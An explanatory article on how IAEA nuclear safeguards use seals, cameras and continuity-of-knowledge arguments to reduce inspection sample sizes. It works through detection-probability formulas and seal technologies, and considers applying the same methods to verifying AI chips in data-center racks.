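# Containment and surveillance as a way to shrink inspection samples, from nuclear stores to AI server racks

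## Why inspectors sample, and what seals and cameras add

Containment and surveillance (C/S) is the use of walls, containers, seals and cameras to keep track of items that an inspector has already checked. It developed in nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, verifies that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. Inspectors measure some of the containers in a store, seal the containers so that any opening can be detected, and leave cameras running. If inspectors return to find the seals and recordings in order, they have grounds for measuring fewer containers than before.

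An international agreement on AI would face the same difficulty. An inspector could open a server rack and check the chips inside, but a large data center has thousands of racks, and a check in March doesn't show what a rack holds in June. Seals and cameras might let inspectors keep relying on the March result. The nuclear case makes it easier to judge how far they could rely on these devices in data centers, because nuclear inspectors have used them since the 1960s and have a formula for how much to measure.

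In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For 2024, the IAEA itself reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, and said the amount of nuclear material under safeguards was still rising. So the number of verifications is roughly level while the amount of material to check increases.

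### A significant quantity, in time

Most safeguards agreements follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for a weapon or for a purpose the state has not explained. "Significant" and "timely" both have numerical definitions.

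The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The SQ for plutonium is 8 kg. For uranium, it is 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg of uranium-235 if it is less enriched. These figures allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, so they are not critical masses.

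Timeliness depends on how fast a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA assumes the state has already built and tested every plant it needs. It would then need 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium metal, one to three weeks from a pure plutonium compound, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to visit more often when the material can be converted faster. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) gave one month as its timeliness goal for detecting the loss of one significant quantity (SQ) of highly enriched uranium.

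The state keeps its own records of the items in each store and the amount of material in each item. Inspectors check these records by weighing containers, counting neutrons or gamma rays, and sometimes sending a sample to a laboratory. An item is a defect if its measured content differs from the record by more than measurement error can explain. Counting containers is not enough, because a thief can replace a container's contents with something worthless without changing the records.

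*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, starts from the fact that inspectors cannot verify every declared item with perfect sensitivity. But they can make theft risky by measuring a random sample. They sort the items into strata, which are groups with similar contents and measurement properties, and draw a sample from each. The sample must be random so that a diverter cannot predict which containers will go unchecked. If an inspector always measured every fifth container, an observant operator could notice the pattern and steal from the others.

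### How many containers to measure

The standard measure of an inspection's strength is its detection probability, the chance that it finds at least one defective item if someone has diverted a stated amount, usually one SQ. The sample has to include a defective item (selection), and the measurement has to show that the item is defective (identification). The IAEA's basic formula calculates the probability of selection and assumes that inspectors will identify any defective item they sample.

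If a store has 500 identical containers, each holding a quarter of an SQ (2 kg if the material is plutonium), a diverter must empty four to get a full SQ. Inspectors need to find only one of those four to expose the theft, which is why sampling works as well as it does.

Suppose the inspectors measure n containers out of N. Any one empty container has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If r containers are empty, the chance that all of them stay out is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself r times. Call the largest chance of a complete miss that the inspectors will accept β. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula:

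n = N(1 − β^(1/r)), rounded up to a whole number.

The IAEA commonly uses three verification levels, with detection probabilities of 0.9 (high), 0.5 (medium) and 0.2 (low). Inspectors enter the detection probability into the formula as 1 − β. For the store, N is 500 and r is 4. At the high level, β is 0.1 and its fourth root is about 0.562, so inspectors may leave at most 56.2% of the containers unmeasured.

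| Verification level | Accepted chance of missing all four (β) | Containers to measure | Exact chance that the sample includes an empty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.9) | 0.1 | 219 | 90.1% |
| Medium (0.5) | 0.5 | 80 | 50.3% |
| Low (0.2) | 0.8 | 28 | 20.6% |

The last column comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without putting any back. The formula approximates it and errs slightly on the safe side here, because inspectors never measure the same container twice.

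Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% nearly triples the work. The low level, 20%, takes little work but looks weak, because four times in five the inspectors leave without having checked an empty container. Its value lies mostly in deterrence, an effect the IAEA calls "essentially non-quantifiable". A one-in-five chance of being exposed as a nuclear cheat might well deter a government, or it might not, and the formula doesn't account for this.

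The safeguards sample grows in proportion to the store, unlike an opinion poll's sample, which is about the same size for a large country as for a small one. With 5,000 containers of the same kind, the high level, a 90% chance of detection, would take 2,189 measurements, because the diverter would still need to empty only four and those four would be ten times rarer than in the store of 500. The sample also grows with the amount in each container. If every container in the store of 500 held a whole SQ, the diverter would need only one, and the inspectors would have to measure 450 for the same 90% chance. If each held a fortieth of an SQ, they would need to measure only 28.

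### When the instrument misses

Inspectors who check a tampered container are less certain to notice the loss if the diverter has skimmed some of the material instead of emptying it. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the material is gone, from partial defects, where some fraction remains, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. A diverter who skims must take from more containers to get the same amount, so inspectors are more likely to select one of them, but each loss is harder to detect.

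Suppose the diverter takes a tenth of the contents of 40 containers in the store, which again adds up to one SQ. In the procedure that Bevill and colleagues describe, inspectors treat an item as defective only if its measured content is more than three standard deviations of the measurement below the declared value. With a quick instrument whose relative standard deviation is 15%, that means a reading below 55% of the declared amount. A container that is still 90% full has only about a 1 in 200 chance of reading that low. At the medium level, the 80 measurements would include about six of the skimmed containers, and inspectors would detect the theft only about 3% of the time.

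By contrast, an instrument with an error of half a percent would detect skimming in any altered container it measured. Ten such measurements would have a 57% chance of including at least one of the 40 altered containers and so catching the theft. This is why inspectors mix methods within one sample, using many quick measurements to detect the theft of a few whole containers and a few precise ones to detect skimming. It is also why the IAEA cautions that the detection probability an inspection achieves may be lower than its verification level.

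The agency plans against the worst case. Bevill and colleagues assume that the diverter picks the number of defective items that makes detection least likely, and they extend this assumption to theft from several strata at once. Their example is an enrichment plant, with invented but realistic figures, that holds 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched and 600 of natural. Inspectors make 137 measurements, including 44 of the enriched cylinders. The diverter's best plan is to take almost everything from one enriched cylinder, about 0.8 SQ, and the rest from the depleted stock. The inspectors have an 8.8% chance of measuring that enriched cylinder and only an 11.2% chance of detecting the theft overall. A headline verification level can therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the diverter takes material from only one stratum.

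The store of 500 containers avoids these complications. It has one stratum, the diverter empties four containers completely, and any instrument will detect an empty container. The sample sizes of 219, 80 and 28 therefore account only for the chance that inspectors select none of the emptied containers.

### Where seals and cameras fit

Those figures are for one visit. If inspectors came back every month, in line with the goal for highly enriched uranium, and drew a fresh sample at the high level each time, they would make 2,628 measurements a year in a store where quite possibly nobody had moved anything. C/S offers a way to avoid many of those measurements.

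The IAEA glossary defines containment as the "structural features of a facility, containers or equipment" that prevent undetected access to items or their undetected movement. A wall that someone could break through therefore still counts, provided that the hole would show. The glossary defines surveillance as the collection of information by inspectors' own observation or by recording devices. It defines a seal as a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a containment, such as a lid and a drum, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the containment. A seal provides evidence of tampering. A determined person with cutters can get past most seals in seconds, but should not be able to hide having done so.

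An intact seal on its own proves little, because someone could cut open the base of a drum and weld it shut again without touching the seal. Inspectors must therefore examine the whole sealing system, which is the agency's term for the seal, the way it is attached and the container it closes.

This equipment is meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that the items are the same ones inspectors verified earlier and that nobody has altered them. Despite the name, inspectors have no direct knowledge of the store between visits. They have a measurement from the first visit and a chain of evidence that connects it to the second, and the chain can fail at any link.

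In law, C/S ranks below measurement. The IAEA's 1972 template gives material accountancy, the keeping and checking of the books, "fundamental importance" and calls containment and surveillance "important complementary measures". The IAEA (2014) kept that ranking when it later began tailoring its approach to each state as a whole, saying that accountancy and its verification in the field would stay at the core.

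The template requires the agency to finish its work in each accounting area by stating how many kilograms of material are unaccounted for, with limits of accuracy. A seal check shows only whether the seal is intact, so any number of intact seals can't provide that figure unless somebody measured the contents first.

C/S also requires measurement after a seal is broken or a camera shows something odd, because someone has to find out whether material is missing. Such an anomaly doesn't prove theft, since operators sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. In *Containment and Surveillance*, Richter interprets the European version of the agreement to mean that the devices are there to register anomalies, rather than diversions, while inspectors are away.

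The IAEA gives four examples of what C/S is for:

- While a verification is under way, it ensures that inspectors check each item only once and that nobody interferes with the samples they take. Otherwise an operator could carry containers from a hall the inspectors had finished with to one they had yet to reach.
- Between verifications, it confirms that an inventory has not changed since inspectors verified it, and so reduces the need for re-measurement.
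- It protects the agency's own equipment, working papers and supplies against tampering.
- It can "freeze" material that inspectors have not yet verified, until they are able to measure it.

Seals and cameras could shrink the sample only if they are used to reduce re-measurement. If they show that nobody has reached the containers since the first visit, the conclusion that the inspectors drew from their first 219 measurements still stands, and most later measurements would only repeat it. Freezing can use the same seal on the same lid, but it preserves no earlier result, and a drum that held sand when it was sealed will still hold sand.

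C/S is now also used for material that inspectors cannot easily reach. Richter points out that the drafters of 1972 were thinking of reactors, fuel factories and enrichment plants, where an inspector could reach the material. Much of it now sits behind heavy shielding or in thick-walled casks that operators mean to keep shut long term. For material that is difficult to verify again, the agency normally applies dual C/S, two measures on the same items, and relies on them more heavily.

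Richter concludes from this that nobody can calculate a detection probability in the usual way where inspectors make only qualitative measurements, or none. The 219 measurements in the store give a 90% detection probability, but an intact seal on a cask has no such figure unless someone has found out how often that kind of seal can be opened without the tampering showing.

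## How a continuity argument reduces re-measurement

Inspectors who skip a measurement are relying on an old result, so they need a reason to think it is still true. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Inspectors verified the items at a known time.
2. From then on, seals, walls and cameras covered every route to the items.
3. The devices worked the whole time, and they are the ones the inspectors installed.
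4. The devices show no access.

If all four premises are true, nobody has reached the items, and the inspectors' conclusions from the earlier visit still hold. A diverter therefore has to make one of the premises false without the inspectors finding out.

### What the premises rule out

The continuity evidence has to begin as soon as the measurement ends. If inspectors measure a container on Monday and seal it on Thursday, the operator has three days to empty it, and the seal can only show that nobody has opened it since Thursday. The measurement also needs independent confirmation. A US federal rule on item monitoring, *§ 74.55*, requires plants to check that sealed items are present and intact, but it covers only items that the plant has measured and whose measurement someone has independently confirmed.

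A seal on a lid covers only one way into a container, so inspectors also have to know that the rest of the container is intact. Abbas and Peerani (2023), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation*, a European course text, note that inspectors now mostly check this by eye. Operators usually choose the containers, so inspectors meet many designs, and some surfaces are hard to see. For a heavy cask, the IAEA can run a seal between the cask and something immovable. If the seal shows that the cask hasn't moved, inspectors don't need to lift it to examine the underside.

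A camera's recordings may show no intruder only because the camera lost power for a weekend or someone swapped the recordings. The IAEA therefore collects "state of health" data, which show whether a device was running properly, and authenticates its recordings to confirm that they came from that device. If someone has compromised a component critical to a device's security, the agency cannot draw any conclusions from that device's data.

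Innocent access invalidates the continuity argument, just as theft does. If a worker opened ten containers to take samples for the plant's own laboratory, inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge for those ten and have to measure them again.

Plants use the same reasoning in their own bookkeeping. Under the Federal Environmental, Industrial and Nuclear Supervision Service's *Provision on Application of Mathematic Statistics Methods for Record and Control* (2011), a non-binding guide from Russia's nuclear regulator, an untouched item with its seals in order keeps its earlier measured value. The same value appears in the opening and closing stock, so the two entries cancel. Measuring the item again would add error. If an operator weighed 500 containers at both ends of the year, with a random error of 10 g each time, the errors alone would give the difference between the two totals a standard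 deviation of about 316 g.

### Four ways to save work

Inspectors can drop a sealed stratum from the population they sample. For example, many power reactors now run for about 18 months between refuelings, so in some years nobody opens the core. In those years, the IAEA still inspects the reactor's inventory but leaves out the fuel in the core, which has been under seal since the previous inspection. Inspectors check that fuel when the operator next opens the reactor.

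Suppose inspectors treated half of the store this way, sealing 250 containers and sampling the other 250. At the high level, a 90% chance of detection, they would measure 110 containers instead of 219. But the diverter can see which half has the seals. Abbas and Peerani show that if inspectors sample every stratum heavily enough to detect the theft of a whole significant quantity (SQ) from it, a diverter gains nothing by splitting the theft between strata. This result assumes perfect instruments and small items, and the enrichment plant that Bevill and colleagues modeled had neither. It also fails once inspectors stop sampling one of the strata. A diverter who emptied two containers in each half of the store would face only a 69% chance of detection by measurement, and one who emptied four sealed containers would face none, so inspectors would have to rely entirely on the seals to detect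 theft from the sealed half.

Another option is to keep every container in the population but check seals instead of contents. The IAEA lists seal verification among its methods for verifying a state's accounts, alongside weighing and chemical analysis. Seal checks can make very demanding inspections practical. *§ 74.55* requires plants to have at least a 99% chance of detecting item losses that add up to five "formula kilograms", a unit in which each kilogram of plutonium counts as 2.5. Losing one 2 kg container of plutonium would reach that threshold. To have a 99% chance of noticing that one of 500 such containers was missing or open, a plant would have to check 495 of them. That is feasible if each check means looking at a seal and reading a number, but much less so if it means measuring plutonium.

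Inspectors can also keep measuring a smaller sample of the sealed containers. This is the usual arrangement in Europe, where, according to Abbas and Peerani, the IAEA and the European Commission periodically re-measure a small random share of the material under containment and surveillance (C/S). For all but the lowest category of material, Russia's Federal Environmental, Industrial and Nuclear Supervision Service advised in its guide a detection probability of at least 50% if the items had only seals or only surveillance, and at least 25% if they had two different types of protection. Each additional type of protection halved the figure again.

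The guide's example has strata of 1,000 items, each containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and a threshold of 8 kg for highly enriched uranium. A stratum with seals alone needs 83 measurements, and one with seals and a second measure needs 36. A 90% detection probability would require 251. The store of 500 containers would need 80 measurements with one type of protection and 35 with two, using the same detection probabilities as the guide's example.

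The time saved can be considerable. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) gives inspection plans for a pond with 500 spent fuel assemblies, each containing 250 fuel pins and 9 kg of plutonium. For a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one SQ, inspectors would examine 219 assemblies with a gamma-ray scanner, at seven minutes each, and another 231 with a camera that records the glow of the fuel, at about a minute each. This would take an experienced inspector 29 hours, excluding setup. For a 50% chance, inspectors would scan 80 assemblies and use the camera on 170, which would take 12 hours. By the same arithmetic, a 20% chance would require about four and a half hours.

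Finally, inspectors can wait longer between measurements. If they measured all 219 containers in the store once a year and checked only the seals and recordings at the other eleven monthly visits, they would make 219 measurements a year instead of 2,628. Measuring a residual sample of 28 at each of those eleven visits would bring the total to 527. But the one-month goal for detecting a loss would still apply, and for most of the year inspectors would have to meet it mainly or entirely with seals and cameras.

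Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory that develops seals and cameras for safeguards, describes the savings in cost and time as "substantial". It has an interest in saying so, but the hours in the fuel pond also support the claim. It is harder to say how much measurement a set of intact seals can safely replace.

### Combining the two chances

Suppose someone has diverted one SQ from the sealed store since the last visit. Let P_CS be the chance that C/S reveals the access, and P_M the chance that re-measurement finds a defective container. We take P_CS as given for now; whether anyone can know it is a separate problem. We also assume that inspectors who find a broken seal will follow it up and discover the theft.

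The diverter escapes only if both checks fail. C/S misses the theft with probability 1 − P_CS, and re-measurement misses it with probability 1 − P_M. If the two are independent, the chance that both miss is the product, and the total detection probability is:

P_total = 1 − (1 − P_CS)(1 − P_M)

Bevill and colleagues use a formula of the same form to combine the detection probabilities of separate strata. Rearranging it gives the amount of measurement that inspectors still need:

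P_M = 1 − (1 − P_total)/(1 − P_CS)

If P_CS is 0.8, reaching a total of 0.9 requires a P_M of 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. This is the medium verification level, which takes 80 measurements in the store.

| Chance that C/S reveals access (P_CS) | Detection probability needed from re-measurement (P_M) | Containers to re-measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 166 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 | 49 |
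| 0.875 | 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.9 or more | 0 | 0 |

Most of the saving comes when P_CS is already high. Seals and cameras that reveal half of all thefts (P_CS = 0.5) save only 53 of the 219 measurements, while raising P_CS from 0.8 to 0.9 saves 80, because the number of measurements required depends on how often C/S misses a theft, and that increase halves the misses.

The saving is therefore very sensitive to P_CS in the range where inspectors would like to work. Two experts looking at the same seals might differ only slightly, putting P_CS at 0.8 and 0.9, but inspectors would measure 80 containers at the lower value and none at the higher. If the lower value is right and they measure none, the total detection probability is 80% instead of 90%.

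The formula also helps explain the Russian percentages. For a total of 0.9, re-measuring at 50% with one type of protection implies a P_CS of 0.8, and re-measuring at 25% with two implies about 0.87. But two independent measures that each detect 80% of thefts would together detect 96%, and no residual sample would be needed. The Federal Environmental, Industrial and Nuclear Supervision Service therefore gave the second measure much less credit than independence would justify, which seems wise, since one power cut or one corrupt guard might defeat both.

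The assumption that C/S and measurement fail independently is easier to defend, because a diverter who has defeated the seals still can't predict which containers the inspectors will measure. The assumption fails if an insider who helped defeat the seals also sees the sample list in advance or can interfere with the measuring instrument.

The two checks also have different weaknesses. Quick measurements would probably miss a diverter who took a tenth of the contents of 40 containers rather than emptying four. But that diverter would have to open 40 seals instead of four, and opening a seal can leave traces however little is taken. If each opening had an independent one-in-three chance of leaving visible traces, inspectors who examined all the seals would be almost certain to find some. Seals therefore give the diverter a reason to empty a few containers completely, which quick measurements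 are good at detecting. This doesn't work against someone who has learned to open that type of seal without leaving a trace, and who can therefore open 40 almost as safely as four.

### When inspectors check only some of the seals

If a store looks intact, that is evidence only about the seals that somebody has examined. The Federal Environmental, Industrial and Nuclear Supervision Service advised plants to check a random sample of seals, large enough to give a 95% chance of finding a bad one if 5% of all the seals are bad. That takes 59 seals out of 1,000 and only 60 out of 10,000. The sample barely grows because the assumed number of bad seals rises with the total.

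This is a reasonable test of whether a plant looks after its seals, but a weak test for diversion, because a diverter in the store of 500 containers needs to open only four, or 0.8% of them. Under the Russian rule, inspectors would examine 57 seals and have about a 38% chance of including at least one of those four. Even with perfect seals, P_CS could be no higher than that. Inspectors would then have to measure 183 containers to reach a total detection probability of 90%, only 36 fewer than without the seal check.

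To get a P_CS of 0.8 from perfect seals, inspectors would have to examine 166 of them, and for 0.9 they would have to examine 219. The second figure equals the number of measurements at the high level because inspectors are again trying to draw one of four bad items from 500. A perfect seal check can therefore replace a perfect measurement one for one, and inspectors gain because checking a seal takes less effort than measuring a container's contents.

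These figures assume that seal checks are free of error, just as the basic sample-size formula assumes error-free measurements. That assumption is doubtful for seals. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quotes an account of how examiners feel and study the seals that inspectors bring back, looking for anything worrying in their appearance. The account calls this "relatively subjective". The IAEA verified more than 17,000 seals in 2021, so examiners can't have spent long on each one.

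Suppose an examiner recognizes a tampered seal 80% of the time. If inspectors bring back 219 of the 500 seals, the chance of detecting the theft of four containers drops from 90% to about 82%. They could make up for this by checking all 500. If the examiner's mistakes are independent, the chance of missing all four tampered seals is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so P_CS is above 99%.

But the mistakes may not be independent. The diverter probably opened all four seals with the same technique, and if the examiner doesn't know what marks it leaves, all four will pass. If there is an 80% chance that the examiner knows the technique, P_CS is only 0.8, however many seals the inspectors bring back. The same error rate measured on individual seals could therefore support a residual sample of 80 containers or none, depending on whether the mistakes are independent.

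False alarms matter less than missed tampering. If examiners wrongly suspected 1% of intact seals, inspectors would have to measure about five extra containers after checking the whole store.

### Errors made before sealing

The conclusion of a continuity argument is that an earlier result still holds, so the conclusion can't be stronger than that result. Suppose someone emptied four containers before the inspectors' first visit. The inspectors measure 80 containers, which gives them about a 50% chance of finding an empty one, and then seal the store. Even if the seals work flawlessly for twenty years, the chance of detecting this theft is still about 50%. P_CS doesn't affect that chance, because nobody has opened a container since the inspectors sealed the store.

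Without seals, the inspectors would have drawn a new sample of 80 at each visit. Each visit would have halved the remaining chance of missing the theft, bringing the total detection probability to about 94% after four visits. Routine re-measurement can catch a theft that earlier samples missed by chance, and this benefit is easy to overlook when counting the measurements that seals save.

A residual sample keeps part of the benefit. If inspectors measure 28 of the sealed containers at each later visit, each sample has about a 20% chance of exposing the old theft. Raising the total chance of detection from 50% to above 90% would take eight such visits. At one visit a month, that would take eight months, far too long to meet the one-month goal.

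It is better to measure material thoroughly before sealing it. Krieger and colleagues report that the IAEA requires a high detection probability before material becomes difficult to access, as spent fuel does in a dry storage cask. They designed their fuel pond inspections with this requirement in mind.

The choice of instrument matters as much as the sample size. An experienced inspector using the simplest viewing device that Krieger and colleagues consider can check an assembly in three seconds, and all 500 in 25 minutes. But they assume that this device can show only that an assembly is spent fuel, and will expose a theft only if every pin is gone. The camera can detect a theft of 30% of the pins or more, and the gamma-ray scanner can detect a single missing pin. Someone who took half the pins from each of two assemblies would have 9 kg of plutonium, more than one SQ, and both assemblies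 would pass the three-second check every time. If inspectors then sealed the pond, they would have continuous evidence that nobody had touched the assemblies since the check, but the plutonium would already be missing.

Even the 29-hour inspection has a gap of this kind, because Krieger and colleagues leave out the possibility that the diverter replaced the stolen pins with dummies that give a similar signal.

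The first measurement can also go wrong after the inspectors have taken their samples. A vulnerability test at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, in October 1990 examined how someone might tamper with samples on their way to analysis. *Maintaining continuity of knowledge on safeguards samples*, a Sandia conference paper, reports that there were several ways to alter the contents of a sample vial, and calls for extreme care during sampling, transport, storage and preparation. The continuity argument relies on this first measurement, which may itself depend on showing that nobody altered the sample before it was analysed.

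### How confidence changes over time

So far P_CS has been a fixed number, but Abbas and Peerani warn that the longer a protective measure stays in use, the more likely it is that an adversary will find and exploit its weaknesses. If P_CS fell from 0.9 by one percentage point a month (an invented rate), the table above shows that the residual sample would grow from zero to 49 containers after five months and 80 after ten.

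Several researchers have tried to better justify confidence in continuity. Blair, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) expected inspectors to rely more on continuity of knowledge as the nuclear industry spread. Their Sandia-led paper, *A New Look at Continuity of Knowledge*, aimed to identify where existing technology fell short. It argues for better tools and methods more than it provides a way to calculate confidence.

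Bean and Tyree (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis for Attaining and Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge*, proposed a statistical model with the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, in mind. Spent fuel would stay there indefinitely, and they wanted to quantify the confidence that it was still where inspectors had concluded it was. Their model uses data such as past accounting violations and existing containment and surveillance methods to estimate how new methods would change the uncertainty. They compare it to the models insurers use to predict catastrophes.

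The comparison with insurance makes safeguards look somewhat better supported by data than they are. Insurers can check their models against many years of storms and claims, and they know when a house has burned down. If someone opens a seal without leaving a trace, inspectors don't record it, so their record of violations omits the cases that matter most.

A model of this kind also has to estimate how likely a theft was to begin with, which the sample-size formula avoids. P_CS is the chance of an alarm if there has been a theft, but confidence in continuity is the chance that there has been no theft if there has been no alarm, and that depends on the prior chance of theft. If P_CS is 0.8 and there are no false alarms, a year without alarms reduces a prior chance of 1 in 100 to 0.2%, and a prior chance of 1 in 10 to about 2%. The seals are the same in both cases, and only the initial trust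 in the government differs. An international inspectorate would have great trouble publishing the prior chance it had assumed, which is a good practical reason to plan inspections around detection probability instead.

The Sandia study *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Nuclear Waste Destined for Geological Repositories*, by Haddal, Finch and Smartt, follows plutonium waste from packaging at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to burial at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. It identifies C/S measures for the stages between the final measurement and disposal underground. Inspectors can't expect to re-measure the waste after burial, so P_M is effectively zero and the total detection probability for any later theft is P_CS.

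## What a seal shows and how reliably

Inspectors in the store of 500 containers would re-measure 80 of them if they thought containment and surveillance (C/S) revealed 80% of thefts, and none if they thought it revealed 90%. To choose between 80% and 90%, they need to know what a seal check involves and how often someone could open a seal without the examiner noticing.

### One seal, from closing to verdict

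The IAEA's traditional seal is metal and no larger than a coin. Richter traces it to a US Internal Revenue Service seal that the agency was using in the fall of 1966. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US later developed soldering techniques to make it harder to tamper with.

Suppose an inspector has just measured one of the 500 containers and wants to seal it. The inside of the seal's metal cap has random scratches and smears of solder, and the agency already has an image of them on file so that examiners can later tell whether the seal that comes back is the one that went out.

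The inspector runs a wire through the lid and the drum, ties a knot inside the body of the seal and snaps the cap onto the base. After that, nobody should be able to separate the cap and base without damaging them, or open the loop without cutting the wire. The seal can stay on the container for years without power or maintenance.

According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, a returning inspector first checks the wire and container for tampering, then cuts the wire and takes all the pieces to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Examiners there compare the inside of the cap with the stored image and look for signs that the seal was opened.

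Examiners can judge the seal only after it reaches Vienna, and for highly enriched uranium that delay uses up part of the one month in which the IAEA aims to detect a loss. The check also destroys the seal, so the inspector has to put a new one on the container before anyone knows whether the old one was sound. If the examiners later find signs of tampering, the new seal has been protecting unknown contents, and someone has to go back and measure them.

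Checking a seal costs more than the seal itself. Nuclear Engineering International quotes an estimate of perhaps a dollar for the material and about two staff to examine the returned seals. If each works 1,700 hours a year, they have about 12 minutes for each of 17,000 seals, including the paperwork.

### Passive seals that inspectors can check on site

The metal seal is passive, meaning it needs no power while in place. Several newer passive seals let inspectors get a result during the visit.

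The IAEA is replacing the metal seal with the field verifiable passive seal, which has a polycarbonate cup and an aluminum plug. The inspector closes it by hand and takes three reference photographs. Swirls, bubbles and flow patterns make each seal unique. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again, and software compares the new images with the old ones. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) cites advances in technology and materials since the agency adopted the metal seal more than 50 years earlier. In 2025 the IAEA still described the changeover as gradual.

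An older alternative, COBRA, uses a loop of multi-strand plastic optical fiber. The ends of the strands form a random pattern inside the seal. The inspector shines a light into them, records the pattern and compares it with an image taken at installation. Abbas and Peerani report that such seals sometimes stay on spent fuel casks for years.

For containers under water, the agency has bolts that replace ordinary lid bolts. Each contains a random arrangement of metal discs and a pin that breaks if someone removes the bolt. An ultrasonic reader detects both the pattern and whether the pin is intact, so an inspector can still identify a bolt whose pin has broken. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), these bolts can last for decades.

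The IAEA uses about 12,000 adhesive seals a year, but only for jobs lasting 24 hours or less, such as keeping a container closed during an inspection.

### Electronic seals

A passive seal can show that someone opened it, but not when. An active seal monitors its own loop and keeps a log. The most common one, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), sends a pulse of laser light around an optical fiber about eight times a second. If a pulse fails to arrive, the seal records an opening with the date and time.

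The log is also useful when a plant had to open a container for a legitimate reason. Inspectors can compare the recorded time with the operator's account and know which part of the camera recordings to watch. The seal can also send its data to Vienna, so the agency doesn't need to wait until the next visit to read it.

Switches and a fine wire foil inside the housing protect the electronics by detecting anyone opening or drilling it. If they detect tampering, the seal erases the cryptographic keys that prove its messages are genuine. The main batteries last about two years, or longer with an external power supply. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, ensures that the seal can always erase its keys.

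The IAEA has begun replacing EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. EOSS uses symmetric encryption, in which the seal and its reader hold the same secret key. In an asymmetric system, the seal signs its data with a private key and the reader checks the signature with a public one, so the reader holds nothing that someone could use to forge a message. By mid-2025, the IAEA had the new seal in eight facilities in four states.

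| Seal | Where inspectors check it | When they have a result | What limits its life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Vienna, after removal | Once it has reached Vienna and been examined | The first check destroys it |
| Field verifiable passive | On site | During the visit | Physical wear; no battery |
| COBRA fiber-optic | On site | During the visit | Physical wear; can last years |
| Ultrasonic bolt | On site, usually under water | During the visit | Physical wear; can last decades |
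| Electronic (EOSS) | On site or remotely | During the visit, or sooner with a data link | Main batteries, about two years |

Electronic seals also let plant staff do some of the sealing. An operator can attach an EOSS seal as long as an IAEA inspector verifies it before anyone removes it. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a Sandia paper, gives the general rule that operators may apply a seal or remove it, but not both. If they did both, the IAEA might never see the seal closed. This rule will be hard to follow at Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where casks will need sealing and unsealing roughly every day for decades. Abbas and Peerani say it would be very difficult to develop a seal that operators could both attach and detach, with no inspector checking it in between, without weakening safeguards.

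### How many seals there are

The number of seals the IAEA checks each year has fallen slightly. In 2009, IAEA staff verified 19,662 seals after removal and 8,532 in place, about 28,200 in total. The IAEA reported totals of 27,900 for 2021 and 26,000 for 2023. Xinhua reported more than 24,000 for 2025, about 15% below the 2009 total. The figure of 17,000 often cited for 2021 includes only passive seals.

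Figures for seals in use are scarcer. An IAEA brochure on the American Nuclear Society's website lists 24,800 seals installed, apparently in 2018. That could mean either seals in place at one time or seals attached during the year.

None of these figures shows how many seals had signs of tampering, let alone how many had been opened without leaving any.

### The container matters as much as the seal

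Someone could cut into a drum and leave its seal intact. Even a perfect seal therefore couldn't maintain continuity of knowledge, as Abbas and Peerani point out, unless inspectors also knew that the container was sound. Inspectors also need to check how the seal is attached, because an unbroken wire is evidence that the lid stayed closed only if the lid can't open while the wire is whole.

A diverter can choose the easiest way in, so a sealing system works only as well as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would discover 95% of thefts through the lids but only 40% through the walls. A diverter who knows this will go through the walls, so the chance that C/S reveals the theft (P_CS) is 0.4. To reach a total detection probability of 90%, inspectors would then have to re-measure 181 of the 500 containers, and better seals would not reduce that number. If they had considered only the seals,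 they would have re-measured none.

For some containers, the IAEA has an instrument that checks the surface better than an inspector can by eye. It scans part of the surface with a laser and maps the cracks, pits and dents in three dimensions. Cutting and rewelding would change the pattern, so inspectors compare the map with an earlier one. If the operator has welded a cask shut, the weld itself can serve as the seal. The IAEA used the instrument on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024.

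A scan takes a couple of minutes, so scanning each of the store's 500 containers once would take about 17 hours. Each scan would cover only one part of a container, and a diverter could cut somewhere else. The method suits a few large casks with known weak points better than hundreds of drums.

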